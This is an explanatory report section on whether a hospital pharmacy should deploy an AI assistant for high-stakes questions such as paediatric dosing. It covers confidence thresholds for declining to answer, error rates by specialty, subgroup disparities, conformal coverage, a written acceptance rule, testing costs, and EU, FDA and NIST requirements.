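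## Deciding whether to deploy a model in a high-stakes specialty

The hospital pharmacy can use corrected confidence to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The pharmacists still have to decide how high that likelihood must be before they rely on an answer, and that depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

### When an answer is worth giving

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost $c$, and let declining be worth nothing. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected value of giving it is $p-c(1-p)$. That is above zero only when

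$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 9 gives 90%, and a penalty of 99 gives 99%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to Chow (1970).

The harm a wrong answer can do differs by subject. A wrong answer about where to store a vial might waste a phone call, while a tenfold overdose could kill a newborn. A model with a 90% chance of being right on either question should therefore answer the one about storage and decline the one about dosing.

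Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tried to put the harm of a wrong answer on one scale for 15,000 test questions. Language models compared the questions four at a time, picking the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. The resulting values ran from 0.07 to 105, which correspond to thresholds of 7% and 99%. The comparisons determined only the ratios between these values, and the researchers chose the median of 2 themselves. The models' ranking also only partly matched that of 25 graduate students (correlation 0.71), so a hospital should have its own staff estimate the harm.

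Weighting errors by their seriousness changed which models scored highest. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini scored higher with the weighting (0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1). Gemini declined far more of the questions that had no proper answer. Sol did better in fields where mistakes do little harm, but lost more points in fields where they are serious.

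Declining to answer usually carries a penalty. If that penalty is $a$, the threshold becomes $(c-a)/(1+c)$, as Lei and colleagues also derive. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 19, a penalty of 1 for declining lowers the threshold from 95% to 90%. But declining can also be useful. If it sends the question to a pharmacist whose slower answer is worth 0.8, then $a$ is −0.8 and the threshold rises to 99%. The same question may therefore need a higher threshold at noon than at 3 a.m., when no pharmacist is on duty.

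### Applying the threshold outside the model

The easiest way to use a threshold would be to state it in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

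The models did little better when the prompt also gave the probability that the answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models almost ignored penalties stated in prompts. In a test by Kalai and colleagues that Moon describes, four leading models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that declines every question.

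Ordinary software should therefore compare the confidence with the threshold. A higher threshold can then never let more answers through, but the confidence still has to be accurate. When Moon corrected the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the result was worse than giving the models the "I abstain" option. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule of this kind gives a model a reason to decline but no information about how likely it is to be right.

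### One threshold, two specialties

Suppose the pharmacists test the assistant on 9,000 general questions and 1,000 about doses for children. They accept every answer above one confidence threshold, and 80% of the answers in each group pass.

| | General | Paediatric dosing | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accepted answers | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Wrong accepted answers | 144 | 120 | 264 |
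| Error rate among accepted answers | 2% | 15% | 3.3% |

The hospital allows an error rate of up to 5% on accepted answers, and the assistant meets that limit overall. In paediatric dosing, however, its error rate is 15%, three times the limit. Paediatric dosing accounts for 45% of the errors but only 10% of the accepted answers.

With the same two error rates, the overall rate would exceed 5% if paediatric questions made up more than 23% of the total. The 3.3% figure would therefore greatly understate the error rate at a children's hospital.

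If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 19, the 680 right paediatric answers gain 680 points and the 120 wrong ones lose 2,280, a net loss of 1,600. The general answers have a net gain of 4,320, so the assistant still comes out ahead overall, at 2,720, but its total would be higher if it answered no paediatric questions. Answering them would be worthwhile only if a wrong dose lost less than 5.7 points.

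For a set of accepted answers, the break-even error rate is $1/(1+c)$, which is 5% when $c$ is 19. But a limit on the average error rate is weaker than a threshold for each answer. Suppose 900 accepted answers are right 99% of the time and the other 100 are right 60% of the time. The overall error rate is 4.9%, just inside the limit, but the hospital would do better to decline those 100.

### Options for the failing specialty

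The pharmacists could set a stricter threshold for paediatric dosing, refer every such question to a person, give the model relevant passages from a drug reference (retrieval), or exclude the subject. To compare these options, suppose the 300 most confident paediatric answers contain 6 of the 120 errors, and retrieval would cut the error rate among accepted answers from 15% to 6%.

| Option | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Questions sent to a pharmacist |
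|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as now | 800 | 120 | 200 |
| Stricter threshold | 300 | 6 | 700 |
| Referral | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Retrieval, same threshold | 800 | 48 | 200 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter threshold looks best here, but only because the example assumes that confidence separates right doses from wrong ones. If confidence didn't separate them, the 300 most confident answers would contain about 45 errors, and no threshold would lower the error rate. The pharmacists also have to confirm the 2% error rate on new questions, because they chose the threshold after seeing these results.

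Referral is the safest choice if the pharmacists have time. At six minutes a question, 1,000 questions take 100 hours, compared with 70 hours under the stricter threshold. Exclusion creates no direct work for the pharmacy, but a nurse who gets no answer may ask a public chatbot instead, and the hospital will never see any errors it makes.

Retrieval keeps the most answers and removes 60% of the errors, but the error rate is still above the 5% limit. It can also introduce errors, as when legal research tools cited law that no longer applied. The pharmacists would need to test the assistant again with retrieval on.

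A stricter threshold, referral and exclusion all require software that recognises paediatric questions. If the software misses 5% of them, the general threshold will be applied to 50 questions. The assistant will answer about 40 of those and get about 6 of the answers wrong. The software could miss a question like "What dose for a 14 kg patient?" because the word "child" isn't in it, so the pharmacists should test how the software sorts questions as well as how the assistant answers them.

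### Leaving the decision to the user

The hospital could instead show staff every answer with the model's confidence in it and let them decide which ones to check. This works only if staff distrust the answers that are likely to be wrong, and the evidence on whether people do so is discouraging.

Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual volunteers hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". The volunteers chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. Multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate of such replies gives the chance that someone relies on a confident error. For GPT-4o this was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese, and for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B it was 25% and 55%.

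Removing the confident wording may not help, since the researchers note that people rely even more on plain answers with no expression of certainty.

If ward staff relied on the assistant as often as the volunteers did in English (66%), they would act on about 79 of the 120 wrong paediatric doses. This is only an illustration, because the volunteers had nothing at stake and couldn't see the answer itself. A nurse might notice that a dose looks too large, but might also check less on a busy night shift. The study tested wording rather than numbers, and Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust a precise confidence figure too much. A hospital that wants to rely on staff judgement should run its own trial that deliberately includes some wrong answers.

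### How declining can widen gaps

A confidence threshold usually improves average accuracy, but some groups may gain little or even lose. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using image and text classifiers on five datasets. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they raised the threshold until the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

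On a set of photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold for answering rose. This happens when a model is more confident in its errors than in its right answers. Suppose a group has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and a threshold keeps 20 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Accuracy drops from 60% on all the answers to 40% on those kept.

Such errors can come from a misleading shortcut. Jones and colleagues give the example of models that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, the patients most likely to need a diagnosis. When the researchers used models trained to have similar accuracy in every group, letting them decline to answer helped every group, but that training requires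 someone to label the groups beforehand.

These classifiers are old, and the groups were not subjects such as cardiology or tax law. Later work shows that the effect also depends on the confidence score. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) set thresholds so that image models would answer about 80% of cases. On bird photographs with mismatched backgrounds, one common score led the models to answer a share of cases in the least-answered group that was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Another score reduced that gap to 4 to 6 points, with slightly more errors overall. On a second dataset, switching to that score raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points.

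A model can therefore serve a specialty poorly by answering fewer of its questions or by giving worse answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that declining to answer can amplify existing disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In the paediatric example, the assistant answered 80% of the questions in both groups, so checking only that share would have missed the problem. An evaluator needs both the share of questions answered and the accuracy of those answers for every subject.

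A single threshold can also fail when the mix of questions changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate on answered science questions below 10%. They calibrated the thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. When hard questions made up half of the test, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3 4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded the limit in any of the 500 trials.

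The researchers first defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have produced the failure artificially. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

Most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. In a stricter version of the method, which also falls back on broader groups, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. A single threshold tuned to answer equally few questions protected the worst group about as well. That result may not hold when the groups are subjects. A high threshold removes hard questions only if the model is unsure about them, so it won't remove wrong paediatric doses that the model gives with high confidence.

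### Coverage overall and in each specialty

Conformal prediction, which produced the prediction sets in the medical tests, has a similar weakness. Its 90% coverage guarantee is only an average over questions like those used for calibration, so high coverage in one specialty can offset low coverage in another.

A 90% coverage guarantee could hold even if the prediction sets for a specialty with 10% of the questions never contained the right answer, as long as every other set did. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a less extreme example, in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, overall coverage is 90.5%, which meets the guarantee. On the paper's real skin images, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for melanoma.

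*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that exact coverage for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions. Calibrating each specialty separately can achieve the more modest goal of coverage for each named specialty, but it requires graded questions in every one, and these may be hard to find for rare conditions.

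A shortfall in one specialty may be due to chance. In the medical test by Testoni and Calixto, the differences in coverage between specialties were about as large as chance would produce. A hospital should check the interval around each specialty's coverage, just as it would for an error rate.

### A written acceptance rule

A written rule stops people from adjusting the standard after they see the results. The pharmacy's rule might read:

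1. The medicines committee names the subjects and sets an error limit and a confidence threshold for each before the final test.
2. Pharmacists grade the assistant's accepted answers in each subject, using questions that nobody used to choose the threshold or adjust the prompt.
3. The assistant may answer in a subject only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its error rate there is below the limit. A good pooled score can't make up for a failure.
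4. If a subject has too few graded answers to meet this test, or the software can't tell which subject a question belongs to, the question goes to a pharmacist.
5. The committee publishes the share of questions answered in each subject beside the error rate.
6. Any change to the model, prompt, drug reference or compression suspends approval until the assistant passes again.
7. Pharmacists grade a random sample of live answers from each subject every month, and the committee suspends any subject that goes over its limit.

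For a 5% limit, these are the smallest numbers of accepted answers that allow a pass:

| Errors found | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 5 | 208 |

The smallest test, 59 answers with no errors allowed, is a poor choice because it often rejects good models. A model with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing it, but a 76% chance of passing a test of 208 answers that allows up to five errors.

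In the worked example, paediatric dosing clearly fails, because the upper bound on its error rate is about 17%. The upper bound for the 7,200 general answers is 2.3%, but the "general" category combines different subjects, and the committee can't approve the category until it has results for each of them.

Each subject also has a 5% chance of passing when its true error rate is right at the limit. To account for this, Salem and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of groups. With ten subjects, each would need a 99.5% bound, and the smallest test a subject could pass, with no errors, would grow from 59 answers to 104. The committee should decide in advance whether it wants that extra protection.

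The same study shows why a model needs new approval after a change. With a threshold set for the ordinary prompt, 7% of Qwen's accepted answers were wrong. When the researchers asked the model to reason first but kept the old threshold, the error rate rose to 20%, twice the limit. A new threshold brought it back to 7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Compression was less dangerous when the researchers set a new threshold for the compressed model, though the share answered by Gemma 3 4B fell from 29% to 6%.

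### The cost of the rule

This much testing takes a lot of work and may keep a useful tool from people who need it. If the assistant answers 80% of the questions, getting 208 accepted answers in each of ten subjects takes 2,600 questions. Writing and grading them at five minutes each would take pharmacists about 220 hours.

Strict limits require even more test questions. If a wrong answer on cancer drugs does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the break-even error rate is 1%. The 430 questions the pharmacists could give this subject would yield about 344 accepted answers, and a single error would be enough to fail the model. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 18% of the time.

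Much of this burden can be reduced. The committee approves subjects one at a time, so the assistant can start with storage and supply while work on cancer drugs continues. After a model update, software can rerun the old questions and show pharmacists only the accepted answers that are new or different. Reusing the same questions works for a few rounds, but developers may gradually fit the system to them, so the pharmacists will need to keep adding new ones.

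A harder problem is that the rule compares the assistant with a fixed limit, when the alternative may be worse. If night staff now rely on a web search that gives the wrong dose 25% of the time, an assistant with a 15% error rate could prevent harm. The hospital should therefore measure how often staff get wrong answers today. Even if the assistant makes fewer errors, a pharmacist on call might be a better solution, and staff may check the assistant's answers less carefully than they check search results.

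The rule is also hardest to meet in rare specialties, which have the fewest questions to test with. These specialties often have the fewest experts to take referrals too, so they may need the tool most. Pooling test questions with other hospitals would help, as long as they all use the same version of the system.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators generally ask how well a system works for its intended use and for different groups of people. Neither is the same as performance by subject. A system could do well on questions about children's symptoms and badly on paediatric dosing, even though both concern the same group of patients. In legal work, groups of people and subjects may not overlap at all.

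The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. These duties do not explicitly include measuring accuracy by medical specialty or area of law, although a provider could reasonably do so when testing for the intended purpose.

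Those duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The listed uses include helping courts to research and interpret the law, but not ordinary research by law firms. The products include many medical devices under the 2024 text.

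The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Some tools that support health professionals don't count if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends reporting results for subgroups such as age, sex and race, and for different clinical sites and equipment. Separate guidance lets manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance if they describe how they will make and test those changes. This is similar to the retesting step in the pharmacy's rule.

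NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) comes closest to recommending tests by subject. It advises measuring accuracy on realistic test sets that represent the expected use, and notes that results may be broken down by segments of the data. A segment could be a medical specialty or an area of law. A hospital or law firm that wants those figures will usually have to ask the supplier for them or run the test itself.
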